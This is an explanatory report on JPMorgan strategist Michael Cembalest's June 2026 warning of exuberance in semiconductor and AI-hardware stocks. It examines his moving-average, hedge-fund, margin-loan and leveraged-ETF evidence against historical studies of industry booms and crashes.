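# JPMorgan's June 2026 warning signs of exuberance in semiconductor and AI hardware stocks

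## What JPMorgan published in June 2026

In late June 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned clients about the share prices of artificial intelligence companies, particularly those that make AI chips and hardware. Michael Cembalest, chairman of market and investment strategy at J.P. Morgan Asset & Wealth Management, which invests clients' money, saw "signs of investor exuberance". He supported this with charts of chip share prices, hedge funds' holdings, share-buying on credit in South Korea, trading in chip options, and funds that multiply the market's daily moves. The main index of chip shares, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX), had more than doubled since the start of the year. It set its record close on June 22, within about a day of the report's release. On December 4 it stood about 36% lower, which exceeds the 20% fall from a peak that investors call a bear market.

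The warning is a small part of *Semiquincententacles* (Cembalest, 2026), a special edition of Eye on the Market, Cembalest's regular letter to clients. The document is about forty pages long, and its main subject is US dominance of world markets in the year of the country's 250th anniversary. Its title combines "semiquincentennial" with the tentacles of an invented animal, half bald eagle and half octopus. Cembalest spent much of it making a case for American assets. He argued that the dollar's place as the world's reserve currency is stable, that foreigners are still buying US securities, and that long-term investors have done far better in US shares than elsewhere. Someone who invested in US shares from 2012 would have earned 13.2% a year up to June 2026, compared with 5.2% in the rest of the world.

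Cembalest discussed exuberance in the fourth of eleven sections, on pages 9 and 10. Most of page 9 is about how profitable US companies are. Technology firms, for example, earned 32.6% on shareholders' equity, against 16.5% in Europe. He turned to exuberance at the bottom of that page, and the evidence fills page 10. He gave no forecast or price target for chip shares there, and did not advise selling them. On the first page, he listed the biggest medium-term concerns for investors in US assets as the federal debt, inflation, a less predictable rule of law, and cuts to government science, and did not include overheated AI shares.

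The cover of *Semiquincententacles* is dated June 2026, with no day. Its most recent charts, of bond yields and share returns, run to June 22, and the podcast version was online on June 23, so the report came out on one of those two days. Cembalest was blunter in the podcast than in print. He found "plenty of signs of exuberance", said the SOX had last looked like this relative to its moving average "sometime in the year 2000", and said a big rise in Korean margin loans "always gives me a nightmare".

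### The signals on page 10

Cembalest began with prices, writing that technical measures for chip stocks had reached levels last seen in the dot-com boom, the surge in internet shares that ended in 2000. One such measure is the gap between an index's current level and its 200-day moving average, the mean of its last 200 daily closing levels. This gap shows how far prices have risen above their recent past.

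He then listed three measures that he described as rising sharply. The first is hedge funds' exposure to chip and hardware stocks. Hedge funds are private investment funds that can hold long positions, which gain when a share rises, and short positions, which gain when it falls. Net exposure is the value of the longs minus the value of the shorts. The second is the total of margin loans on the Korean stock market. A margin loan is money that a broker lends an investor to buy shares, with the shares as security. If prices fall, the broker can demand more collateral, which is known as a margin call, and sells the shares if the investor cannot provide it. The third is retail activity, meaning trading by private individuals, in semiconductor options. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date, and its price is called the premium.

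Cembalest said the effect of rebalancing by leveraged chip ETFs on world equity markets had grown fivefold since early 2024. A leveraged ETF is an exchange-traded fund that aims to return a multiple of the daily move in an index or a share, usually two or three times. To restore that multiple, the fund has to rebalance near the end of each trading day, buying if prices rose and selling if they fell.

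Six charts support these points:

| What the chart measures | Who compiled the data | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the SOX from its 200-day moving average, in percent | Bloomberg and J.P. Morgan Asset Management | June 15, 2026 |
| Hedge funds' net exposure to chip and hardware stocks, as a share of their total net exposure | Morgan Stanley | May 2026 |
| Margin loans outstanding on South Korea's KOSPI and KOSDAQ markets, in trillions of won | Korea Financial Investment Association and J.P. Morgan Asset Management | June 5, 2026 |
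| Average daily premium traded in semiconductor options, by month, as a multiple of the 2020 average | Bloomberg and Citadel Securities | May 28, 2026 |
| Assets of leveraged ETFs, split into technology and other sectors | Bloomberg and Citadel Securities | May 18, 2026 |
| Shares that leveraged chip ETFs must trade for every 1% move in the S&P 500 index of large US companies | Morgan Stanley | May 2026 |

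Most of the data in the charts were several weeks old by June 22, and even the price chart stops a week before the peak. Four of the six charts draw on Morgan Stanley or Citadel Securities, which trade in these markets, so those charts depend on what the firms can see and how they count it. The options chart only loosely matches the text, because Cembalest wrote about retail activity, while the chart's title refers to all premium traded, with no mention of who paid it.

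A final bullet point names four other indicators "also flashing red", without a chart or a figure for any of them:

- Market breadth, which is the extent to which many shares, and not just a few, take part in a rise, was very low.
- Stocks with high price-to-sales ratios made up an elevated share of total market value.
- Put/call premiums had collapsed. A put is an option to sell and protects its holder against a fall; a call is an option to buy. A collapse suggests that investors were paying little for protection compared with what they paid to bet on gains.
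- Margin debt was high relative to M2, a measure of the money supply that consists mostly of cash and bank deposits.

The phrase "red flags" comes from the headline of The Decoder's *J.P. Morgan sees a pile of red flags in the AI market*, while Cembalest's own terms were "exuberance" and "flashing red". That difference is only one of tone, but the article also misreports a figure about a basket of 42 AI-related companies in the S&P 500 that J.P. Morgan tracks. It said these companies had driven 65% to 80% of the index's profits, revenues and investments since ChatGPT launched in 2022. Cembalest's figure covers returns, profits and capital spending, not revenues. The article left out returns, meaning shareholders' gains, which are the item most relevant to a warning about prices.

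The corrected figure is weaker evidence of exuberance than it first appears. If the same companies produced most of the market's gains and most of its profits, earnings supported their share prices at least in part. The figure does show that the market depended on these companies, so an investor in a broad US index fund had, in effect, made a large bet on AI. The figure also depends on which 42 companies J.P. Morgan chose to count.

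### Why chip shares stand for the AI boom

Five of the six charts are at least partly about chips or hardware, or about the Korean market, where two of the world's largest memory-chip makers have their main listings. Chip companies feature so heavily because AI spending flows to them. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that buy much of the world's AI hardware. (Meta mostly buys for its own use.) The hyperscalers' capital spending pays for data centers and the processors and memory inside them. *Korea still riding AI investment supercycle, but risks are building* (Lee, 2026) described how hyperscalers' spending of hundreds of billions of dollars was lifting Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the two Korean memory makers.

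In the section after the warning, Cembalest gave figures for several of the links. Commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic made up around half of the $2 trillion in future revenue that large cloud providers had under contract. Nvidia was on course to earn about 75% of AI processor revenue in 2026, down from 85% in 2023, as Google, Amazon and others designed their own chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had cited at least $1 trillion of demand for its two newest product lines through the end of 2027.

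If the developers' revenue disappoints, they will rent less computing capacity, so the hyperscalers can postpone the next data center and chip makers lose the order. Cembalest had worried about this well before June. His *Eye On The Market* outlook for 2026 listed four medium-term risks, including a possible "metaverse moment" for hyperscaler profits after $1.3 trillion of capital spending and research. The phrase recalls Meta's costly investment in virtual worlds, which shareholders turned against in 2022. In J.P. Morgan's client webcast on *Semiquincententacles*, held the day after publication, he said that customers' migration to cheaper AI models was probably the most important thing to watch over the next 12 to 18 months, because it threatened the developers' growth. He thought the hyperscalers' debts looked fine, except for Oracle's. These concerns about demand for AI are separate from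 the charts on page 10, which are about how investors had positioned themselves. Either problem could occur without the other.

The SOX, the usual yardstick for chip shares, tracks 30 large chip companies listed in the United States. Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor* defines its members as companies primarily involved in designing, distributing, manufacturing and selling semiconductors. The index weights them by a modified form of market value, so bigger companies count for more. It is an imperfect gauge of AI because some members mainly sell chips for cars and industrial machines.

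The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX) closed 2025 at 7,083.13 and reached 14,634.72 on June 22, a gain of 107% in under six months. Nearly all of that gain came after March. According to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026), the SOX rose 87.8% in the second quarter, its largest quarterly gain in records that go back to 1994 and larger than any in the dot-com years. Investing.com's *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX)* (2026) shows that the index rose 6.4% in the last session before June 22 and another 2% on June 22, when it reached its record close. The next day, technology shares led the Nasdaq Composite down 2.2%, according to the brokerage Wellington Shields (2026).

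Investors showed little of this enthusiasm for the companies that were buying the hardware. Vanguard, the fund manager, put the SOX's return for the six months to June 30, 2026 at 93%, compared with 9% for the S&P 500 and a loss of 1% for the "Magnificent Seven", a group of giant technology companies that includes Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. AI companies other than hyperscalers returned 100%.

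### Too high, due to fall, or prone to fall hard

"Exuberance" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

It can mean that prices were too high because chip companies would not earn enough over the years to justify them. Testing this requires earnings data, usually in the form of the forward price-to-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by the earnings per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months. None of the six charts includes earnings. The price-to-sales ratio is the only indicator that compares share prices with business results, and Cembalest gave no number for it. Others in the industry doubted that prices had become detached from business results. A week before the peak, Merrill's *Capital Market Outlook* (2026) judged that the AI rally was not necessarily a bubble and described it as a structural shift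 that would take years, on an uncertain timetable.

Saying that prices will fall soon is a much stronger claim. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked about "irrational exuberance" in share prices in December 1996, and the US market roughly doubled before it peaked in March 2000. Judging a timing signal requires knowing how often prices fell within months of such a reading and how often they kept rising. Citi's *Opportunity Seeking Amid Complacency* (June 16, 2026) made a mild claim of this type. It reported that one of the bank's sentiment indicators had signaled complacency, which in the past had pointed to more muted near-term returns, and suggested that a pullback could be a chance to buy. Moving averages are also ambiguous. Early on June 22, all twelve moving-average rules that Investing.com applies to the SOX gave a "buy" signal, because trend-followers treat a price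 far above its average as a sign of strength. The same kind of gap reminded Cembalest of 2000. His report appeared almost exactly at the top, but he had not predicted the date, and one coincidence is weak evidence that the signal can time a fall.

The remaining claim is that a fall in chip shares, whatever its cause, will lead to further falls. When prices drop, brokers make margin calls and sell the shares of clients who cannot pay. Hedge funds that hold the same shares cut their positions together, a danger that investors call crowding. Leveraged ETFs sell before the close to restore their multiples. Each round of selling lowers prices further and can set off the next. Most of page 10 bears on this claim, and Cembalest himself explained the mechanism for leveraged ETFs. The claim could be true even if chip shares were fairly priced in June and the first drop had nothing to do with AI. It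 could fail if other buyers stepped in or if forced sales were small relative to normal daily trading. Chase's *Economic outlook*, from another part of JPMorgan, interpreted June's setback as a rotation out of the most crowded shares into other sectors, which would mean that much of the money stayed in the stock market.

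## How far chip stocks had risen above their 200-day average

The price chart on page 10, which Cembalest titled "Acid flashback", compares the SOX with its own recent past. For each trading day it plots the gap between the close and the 200-day average, as a percentage of that average. With $P_t$ as the close on day $t$, the gap is

$$\text{gap}_t = \frac{P_t}{\frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=0}^{199} P_{t-i}} - 1$$

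An investor who bought one unit of the index at each of those 200 closes would have paid the 200-day average per unit, so the gap is also that investor's percentage profit.

For the same total gain, a faster rise leaves an index further above its 200-day average. If an index stays at 100 for 140 trading days and then climbs in equal steps to 170 over the next 60, it averages 100 during the flat stretch and 135 during the climb. Its 200-day average is therefore 110.5, and the index stands 54% above it. If the same climb had taken all 200 days, the average would be 135 and the gap only 26%.

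If the index then stays at 170, the gap shrinks to 29% after another 60 days and to zero after 200. StockCharts' *Semiconductors Explode Higher* noted in late April 2026, writing about the SOX, that a stretched reading can correct through time as well as through a fall. A very wide gap must eventually narrow, because holding it at 62% through constant growth would require an index to nearly triple every 200 trading days, or about nine and a half months. The fact that every very wide gap in history eventually closed therefore follows from arithmetic and is not evidence that a crash is coming.

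The gap also uses only prices, so it doesn't measure valuation. It can be the same for an index whose companies have tripled their profits as for one whose companies are losing money. According to StockCharts, the SOX was 48% above its 200-day average in late April, while its price-to-earnings ratio was 30% below its late-2025 high. Earnings had therefore grown faster than prices since that high.

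A wide gap is only loosely connected with a fall, because it does not force anyone to sell as a margin call does. People who bought early may want to protect their large profits, and people who bought last week have no earlier gains to absorb losses. Some trend-followers hold shares until the price drops below the 200-day average. From 65% above, the SOX would have to lose 39% to reach that level, or somewhat less in practice, since the average would keep rising for a while. Investors who follow this rule therefore sit through most of a crash and then add to the selling.

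### The readings of spring 2026

The gap widened from 48% in late April to 62% by mid-May. Advisor Perspectives' *Parabolic Semiconductor Rally Is Pricing In 2028 Already* (2026) gave the 62% figure on May 13 for the iShares Semiconductor ETF, a fund that closely follows chip shares. Michael Hartnett, chief investment strategist at Bank of America, gave the same figure for the SOX on May 15, in a note that Tickmill's *Institutional Insights* (2026) summarized. ByteTree's *Flying on Semiconductors*, a newsletter available by June 2, put the index 65% above its average and called that extreme. It put world shares 9.6% above their average, which it did not consider extreme.

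Cembalest printed no number beside his chart, whose data end on June 15. At its record close on June 22, the PHLX Semiconductor Index was almost certainly more than 65% above its 200-day average. Barchart's *PHLX Semiconductor Index ($SOX)* shows that the index gained about 27% in the month before its final rise to the record. Only about a tenth of the days in a 200-day average change in a month, so the average rises much more slowly. A rough calculation puts the gap above 70%.

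The gap became so wide because nearly all of the year's gain came after March. If the index had doubled steadily over two years, it would have been much closer to its 200-day average.

The relative strength index (RSI), another technical measure, was also unusually high. It compares the size of an asset's recent gains with that of its recent losses on a scale from 0 to 100, and traders usually call anything above 70 "overbought". Calculated from weekly prices, the SOX's RSI reached 85.5 in the spring, its highest since the peak of March 2000, according to *Why Semiconductor Stocks Are Suddenly Flashing Warning Signs*, a Reuters story reprinted by Inside Retail. Calculated over 14 days, it was 85.1 on April 24. Ter Schure (2026), in *SOX Hits Extreme Overbought Levels*, found only two higher readings in the SOX's history, in 1995 and 2011.

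That pair does not include March 2000, the most famous peak in the history of chip shares, when the daily reading stayed below that of April 2026. An analyst using a 14-day window would therefore have had no reason to mention the dot-com boom, though it would have been the main comparison on a weekly window. Ter Schure expected a drop of 5% to 11%, then further gains over some weeks, then a higher than usual risk of loss over a year. The second and third parts fit what happened, but most outcomes would fit a forecast that shares would fall, rise and fall again.

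### What followed earlier extremes

*Semiconductor Stocks Trade Like 1720s Mississippi Bubble* reported that Hartnett found only two readings comparable to the SOX's in data going back to 1700. One was for the French market in 1720, at the height of a mania for shares in a company with trading rights in Louisiana. The other was for the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index heavy in technology shares, which was 55% above its 200-day average in March 2000. The Nasdaq fell 78% over the next two and a half years.

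Hartnett's figure of 62% for the SOX is not directly comparable with the Nasdaq's 55%, because the SOX holds 30 companies in one volatile industry, while the Nasdaq Composite holds thousands, whose movements partly cancel out. A fairer comparison is with the SOX in 2000, and by that measure the 2026 reading was probably not a record. TheStreet Pro's *Liftoff or Top* (2026) describes the SOX taking off from around 500 in 1999 and then nearly doubling in the late winter of 2000. An index that is flat and then doubles in 40 trading days ends up 82% above its 200-day average, and the SOX had already been climbing for months before it nearly doubled, which would have made the gap larger. Cembalest likewise wrote of levels last seen in the dot-com boom and did not call them unprecedented.

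Comparing chip stocks with two famous bubbles is also selective, because people remember both bubbles for their collapse. A fair test would include every time a market rose this far above its average, whatever happened next. Bespoke's *Documenting the Rally* came closer to this for the SOX, using the shorter 50-day average. In the spring of 2026 the index was 33% above that average, a level it had reached only three times before, in December 1998, March 2000 and November 2002.

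One of those three marked a top. The boom continued for another 15 months after December 1998, and anyone who sold then missed the most profitable part of it. In November 2002 the long bear market had just passed its low, and the gap was wide because prices were rebounding from very depressed levels.

| Date | Reading | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | SOX at least 33% above its 50-day average | Chip shares peaked 15 months later |
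| March 2000 | SOX at least 33% above its 50-day average; Nasdaq Composite 55% above its 200-day average | The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% in two and a half years |
| November 2002 | SOX at least 33% above its 50-day average | The low of the bear market had already passed |
| Late April 2026 | SOX 48% above its 200-day average | The index rose roughly 40% by June 22, and was below its late-April level on December 4 |
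| May 15, 2026 | SOX 62% above its 200-day average | The index set its record five weeks later |

Whether the April reading was a false alarm depends on how long an investor could wait. Someone who sold then missed a further rise of roughly 40% over two months, but by December 4 the index was below their selling price.

Three precedents are too few to estimate odds, and the SOX's history is too short to include many more. Nasdaq dates the index from December 1, 1993, so it covers only one dot-com boom, and the index moved differently then than in 2026. TheStreet Pro noted that in 1999 the SOX rose with only tiny pullbacks, each low higher than the last, whereas in early 2026 it lost nearly 20%, with a series of lower lows, before rising sharply.

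Some commentators were far more certain than this record allows. Advisor Perspectives' May article held that every parabolic chip rally in modern memory had ended the same way, and that such stretched readings come late in a move. Chip shares did peak within six weeks. But the December 1998 reading came in the middle of a move, and analysts tend to call a rally "parabolic" once they already expect a fall.

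The dot-com comparison rests on more than the SOX. *How the AI trade is stirring dotcom-era jitters across global markets* (Zhang, 2026) reported on June 11 that Bank of America had also found the valuation gap between expensive and cheap shares at extremes seen only before the bust of March 2000. Unlike the 200-day gap, that measure involves valuation, but it has the same single precedent.

### Forty industry booms and what became of them

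A larger sample requires other industries and a longer history. The best-known study of this kind began as a reply to Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics who does not believe that share prices form bubbles. Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and he disputes that such declines are predictable. He argues that historians select the booms that burst, whereas the later returns of all shares or portfolios that have risen a great deal are not unusually low on average. He concludes that nobody has found a systematic way to identify a bubble in advance.

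Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this on US industries from 1926 to 2014. They sorted listed companies into 48 industries and looked for every case in which an industry's shares returned at least 100% over two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a return of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. These criteria gave 40 run-ups since 1928. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point within the following two years.

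Twenty-one of the 40 run-ups (53%) ended in a crash. The chance of such a crash in a randomly chosen two-year period is 14%, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is It Possible to Identify Bubbles* (2017). Crashes were also more common after larger run-ups. Of the industries that had beaten the market by 50 points, 20% crashed, compared with 80% of those that had beaten it by 150 points.

Fama was still right about average returns. After a run-up, industries gained an average of 7% over the next year and nothing over two years, almost the same as the overall market. The two-year average was about zero because the 21 industries that crashed returned −42% and the 19 that didn't returned +46%.

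So the disagreement is partly about what a prediction should do. The size of a run-up is a good sign that a large loss has become much more likely, but it does not help investors beat the market on average. A warning of a large loss matters to someone who may need the money within two years or who has borrowed to invest. A comparison with safe Treasury bills is less favorable to Fama, since the industries' average return over two years was 10 percentage points lower. But the market did equally badly in those periods, so moving from the booming industry into other shares would not have helped on average.

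Betting on a crash was hard even for investors who correctly expected one, because prices could keep rising for months. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices on average rose another 30% and peaked six months after the run-up first met the definition. Computer hardware met it in March 1999 and then rose another 113% over 17 months. Electronic equipment, the industry that includes chip makers, met it in December 1999 and rose another 31% in the three months before its peak. Its largest fall within the two-year window was 75%.

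The rise in chip shares in 2026 almost certainly meets the same definition. The SOX more than doubled in under six months, while the S&P 500 rose far less. The match is imperfect because the electronic equipment industry of 1999 contained 347 companies, while the SOX has 30, and the researchers counted from the month an industry first qualified, not from its peak. In June, the study would still have implied a roughly one-in-two chance of a 40% fall within two years. A 40% fall from its record close would take the SOX to about 8,781. On December 4, 2026, the index was above that level, with a year and a half of the two-year window left.

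The 40 US cases amount to fewer than 40 independent ones, because several industries often boom and crash together. Four of the 21 crashes followed the boom of the late 1920s, and four more came from the dot-com years. Greenwood and colleagues adjusted their statistics for this overlap and repeated the analysis on 107 run-ups in 31 other countries between 1987 and 2012. Of these, 53 crashed, almost the same share as in the United States, and average returns were again unremarkable. In South Korea, three of five crashed. The foreign cases are not fully independent either, since many countries shared the dot-com boom, but the similar results make it less likely that the US result was luck.

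### Which booms crashed

Greenwood and colleagues then compared the run-ups that crashed with those that did not. Prices in the crash group tended to have become more volatile and to have risen more abruptly, which the researchers call acceleration. Companies had issued more shares, newer companies had outperformed older ones, and the price-to-earnings ratio of the whole market had risen. With so few cases and so many features, some will appear to matter by chance, but after correcting for this, the researchers still found at least five that helped to predict returns.

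On two of these features, chip shares in June 2026 looked like the crash group. Acceleration is plain from how much of the year's gain came after March. Volatility had also jumped. Advisor Perspectives' *Chip Stocks’ Best Quarter Ever Is Ending With Some Wild Swings* (2026) reported on June 30 that a gauge of expected swings in chip shares, derived from option prices, was up 83% for the year. During June the SOX had moved by less than 1% on only one day. It had gained 7.9% on one day and lost more than 10% on another. (Hartnett had listed collapsing volatility among the symptoms of a bubble a month earlier, so analysts did not even agree on which direction was ominous.)

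The evidence on share issues is weaker because it covers the whole market, while the study measured share issues within the booming industry. Investors quoted by Zhang thought the pace of new listings matched the pace before the declines of 2000 and 2008.

Judged by the age of the companies, the chip rally looked more like the booms that did not crash. The spectacular gains of 1999 often went to newly listed firms, whereas those in the spring of 2026 went to some of the oldest chip companies. Inside Retail reported that Micron and AMD had more than doubled since the end of March and Intel had nearly tripled. All three companies date from the 1960s or 1970s. A full test would need the returns of every listed chip company by age, but these three gains make it hard to argue that new entrants were driving the boom.

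Two features that investors often cite did not help identify which run-ups would crash. Heavy trading was common both in run-ups that crashed and in those that did not. Sales growth did not distinguish the two groups in the US either, though it had some predictive power abroad. This matters for 2026 because analysts expected chip companies in the S&P 500 to increase their earnings by about 95% that year. Earnings are different from sales, and rapid growth may well justify a high price. But it did not reliably protect investors in earlier booms, perhaps because share prices already assumed that the growth would last.

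### Evidence that points the other way

The evidence above concerns whole industries after extreme rises. *Moving Average Distance as a Predictor of Equity Returns* (Avramov, Kaplanski and Subrahmanyam, 2021) looked at individual US shares instead. It found that shares whose average price over the last 21 days was far above their 200-day average went on to do better than shares whose 21-day average was far below it.

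This is close to Cembalest's measure but has the opposite implication. Both results can be true because Avramov and his co-authors compared shares with one another at the same moment, while Cembalest's chart compares one industry with its own past at a rare extreme. In a ranking of shares, a stock could place near the top with a fairly ordinary gap, and could count as a winner while the whole market fell. An investor choosing between two chip makers in June could have taken the wider gap as a reason to buy, while an investor deciding how much to hold in chips could have taken the industry's gap as a reason for caution.

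Economists also have a more formal test for runaway prices, which Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015) set out in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*. It starts from the idea that a normal share price resembles a random walk, in which today's level does not help to predict tomorrow's change. In an explosive series, the higher the level, the larger the next rise tends to be. The test estimates

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \beta\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

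where $y$ is usually the ratio of price to dividends and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. (The full version adds earlier changes in $y$.) A random walk has $\beta = 0$, and a value clearly above zero indicates explosive growth. The researchers repeat the estimate over a great many overlapping stretches of data, which lets them date the start and end of each episode.

This is a better test for a bubble than the 200-day gap because it has a statistical threshold, whereas "far above average" is a matter of opinion, and because dividing prices by dividends removes the part of a rise that payouts to shareholders can explain. It can detect explosive price growth but, like the 200-day gap, can't show when that growth will stop. Dividends are also a poor guide to chip companies that reinvest most of their profits, so earnings would be a better measure when applying the test to the SOX.

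### Hunter's comparison with 1999

Jason Hunter, another JPMorgan analyst, is a technical strategist who works mainly from price charts. On July 1, nine days after the SOX peaked, he wrote that chip and hardware shares had diverged from those of the hyperscalers buying the hardware. Eastmoney's *事关AI交易！小摩：美股这一现象像极了互联网泡沫破裂前夕* (2026), a Chinese report on the note, said he compared this with 1999, when shares of telecom equipment makers rose ever more steeply while those of the companies spending heavily to build networks fell far below their highs. The dot-com boom ended less than a year after the 1999 split first appeared.

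When a supplier's share price rises while its customers' share prices fall, investors are implying two different views of the same investment. This gives the pattern an economic logic that distance from a moving average lacks. The supplier's revenue comes from its customers' spending. Investors who mark down the customers because they doubt that the spending will earn a return also put pressure on the customers' managers to cut it, which would reduce the supplier's orders. Either the customers' shares are too cheap because the spending will earn a return, or the supplier's shares are too expensive because it won't.

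Investors may, however, think that the hardware will be useful but that competition will pass the benefit on to the hyperscalers' own customers. In that case, suppliers can prosper for as long as the hyperscalers feel unable to stop buying. The hyperscalers' shares could also catch up with the suppliers', which would close the gap harmlessly. Hunter allowed for that possibility and was watching whether the hyperscalers could stabilize over the summer, which he thought might reduce the risk of a market pullback in the autumn.

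JRJ's *摩根大通警告：市场正重演1990年剧本分化，未来几周至关重要！* (2026), another Chinese report, gave Hunter's price levels on July 23. The SOX had to regain a band between 12,769 and 13,333, which is 9% to 13% below its record close, or it risked falling about 30% from the June high, to 9,975. (Measured from the record close, the fall would be 32%.) Hunter also saw the possible drop as an opportunity if the index steadied near 10,000. Among the chipmakers' customers, Alphabet needed to climb back above $381 to show that it had stabilized, and Microsoft had to regain $400 and then $438.

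The SOX did fall below 9,975. It was back above 10,000 on December 3 but lost 6.4% the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*), which left anyone who had bought at Hunter's level of 9,975 and held on with a loss of about 6%.

This forecast was more useful than Cembalest's chart because it gave a condition, a direction and a number, so readers could check it. But it came a month after the peak, when the index had already lost at least 13%, and the number was based on past price patterns, not an estimate of what chip companies were worth. One success cannot show whether such levels work in general. Among the industries that Greenwood and colleagues studied, about half of all run-ups on this scale led to a fall of 40% or more within two years, so a warning of a 32% fall was less bold than its precise target suggests.

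## Hedge funds' exposure to chip and hardware stocks

Hedge funds often cannot wait out a fall in prices, because they buy shares partly with borrowed money and work within risk limits that tighten when markets become volatile. This makes it dangerous for many funds to crowd into the same stocks. The hedge-fund chart on page 10 of *Semiquincententacles* gives a rough measure of this crowding. It shows the share of hedge funds' total net exposure that was in global chip and hardware stocks from 2016 to May 2026.

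Cembalest said this share was rising sharply, but he gave no figure for the latest month and did not identify the funds. Morgan Stanley supplied the data. As a prime broker, it lends to hedge funds, holds their shares and settles their trades, so it can see its clients' positions. The sample probably consists of those clients, who may not resemble the industry as a whole.

Goldman Sachs, another large prime broker, has also published data on its clients' holdings. Vincent Lin, who co-heads the team that analyzes the data, said in a Goldman Sachs interview on July 22 that chip companies made up 10% of the clients' net investment in stocks at the start of 2026. That figure peaked at 24% in June, by far the highest on Goldman's record, and had fallen to 18% by the day of the interview. Goldman's measure excludes hardware, so its level isn't comparable with Morgan Stanley's, but both measures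 moved in the same direction.

### How the share can rise without any buying

Chip stocks can become a larger share of a hedge fund's net exposure (its long positions minus its short positions) even if the fund buys no more of them. Suppose a fund has $180 million of long positions and $100 million of short positions. Its net exposure is $80 million, and if $32 million of that is in chips, the chip share is 40%. If the fund then becomes nervous about the economy and adds $20 million of shorts in other industries, its net exposure falls to $60 million and the chip share rises to 53%.

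| What happens | Longs | Shorts | Net exposure | Net exposure to chips | Chip share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 180 | 100 | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| The fund adds 20 of shorts outside chips | 180 | 120 | 60 | 32 | 53% |
| Its chip shares rise 50% and it does nothing | 196 | 100 | 96 | 48 | 50% |
| It cuts every position by a quarter | 135 | 75 | 60 | 24 | 40% |

The last row shows the opposite problem. The fund has sold a quarter of its chip shares, which would lower the price if many funds did the same, but the measure hasn't changed. Gross exposure, which is longs plus shorts, does show the change, falling from 280 to 210.

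Rising prices alone could account for roughly 9 of the 14 percentage points by which Goldman's figure rose in 2026, from 10% to the June high of 24%. A fund that started the year with $10 of its $100 in chips and made no trades would have had $20.70 in chips by June 22, after the SOX's 107% gain. If its other $90 had not changed in value, chips would have made up 19% of the total.

The other 5 points could have come from shorts elsewhere, as in the table. Goldman Sachs' *How Hedge Funds Are Trading Semiconductor Stocks* (2026), published on May 22, reported that clients' short positions in US index products and exchange-traded funds were at a ten-year high, but that their net leverage (net exposure relative to capital) was roughly flat. According to Lin's July interview, the net exposure of funds that pick individual stocks had reached a four-year high by early June. Since total net exposure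 was not shrinking, shorts elsewhere are unlikely to explain all 5 points.

Purchases of US chip shares do not explain it either. In the month before the May article, Goldman's clients net sold more of these shares than those of any other US subsector, and they had become slight net sellers for the year. "Hedge funds have not been chasing," Lin said. He said some funds had to sell because the rally had made chips too large a part of their portfolios.

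Purchases of Asian stocks are a more likely explanation. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds hit decade-high buying spree in Asian equities*, relaying a Reuters report on a Morgan Stanley client note, said hedge funds' net purchases of South Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese stocks in the week to May 7 were the largest in over ten years. The note covered all industries, but these markets include SK Hynix, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chip maker. Funds had probably taken profits on American chip companies while adding to Asian ones. Their holdings may also simply have risen faster than the SOX.

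In May, Lin thought the selling pointed to restraint, not euphoria. In July he said the AI trade "had become very crowded". These judgments are compatible because the first was about funds' recent trading and the second about how much they still owned. The size of their holdings matters more for the risk of forced selling, since a fund that sells a tenth of its chip shares while their price doubles still has far more to lose than before.

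### Crowding and limits on value at risk

Hazeltree, which provides software to hedge funds, measures crowding in a share by counting how many funds among its clients are long or short the share and comparing the result with shares of similar size in the same region. This score gives a $50 million fund the same weight as a $20 billion one, and because it is relative, it cannot show that the whole market has become crowded. Morgan Stanley's measure counts dollars, so one enormous fund could move it. Neither measure compares the holdings with normal trading volume, which determines how quickly funds could exit their positions.

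Portfolios that look diversified can also be crowded. Lin found that, as of early June, all of stock-picking funds' positive alpha (the part of a return that the overall market's movement does not explain) came from AI infrastructure. A memory maker, a power equipment maker and a cloud company all depended on AI infrastructure spending, even if a manager who owned all three thought of them as separate ideas.

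Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou, a strategist at JPMorgan, wrote in June 2026 about how risk limits can turn such positions into a wave of selling. Many funds cap their value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a small share of days. At 95% confidence, that means one day in twenty. If daily returns follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with an average near zero, the largest position a fund can hold is

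$$V = \frac{\text{VaR limit}}{1.645 \times \sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the daily volatility, the standard deviation of daily returns, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the worst 5% of days. With a limit of $10 million and volatility of 2%, the fund can hold about $304 million of shares. If volatility doubles to 4%, it can hold only $152 million.

The fund must then sell half of its position, even if its manager still likes the shares and nobody has asked for collateral. Its sales push the price down. Big price moves raise the next estimate of volatility, which lowers the limit again for this fund and for every other fund that holds the same shares and calculates risk similarly. The rule is sensible for each manager, but it depends on other investors being willing to buy.

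A sharp rally can start this too, because large gains raise volatility just as large losses do. Higher prices also make the position bigger. A fund that held $304 million of chip shares at the limit would own $608 million after they doubled, and would have to sell half even if volatility stayed at 2%. Lin described something close to this in May. These funds dampen a rise by selling into it, whereas leveraged ETFs amplify it by buying, but both sell when prices fall.

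VaR is also a poor guide to the worst days, because it estimates how often losses will exceed the $10 million limit but not by how much. On the June day when the SOX lost more than 10%, a fund with $304 million in the index would have lost over $30 million, three times its limit.

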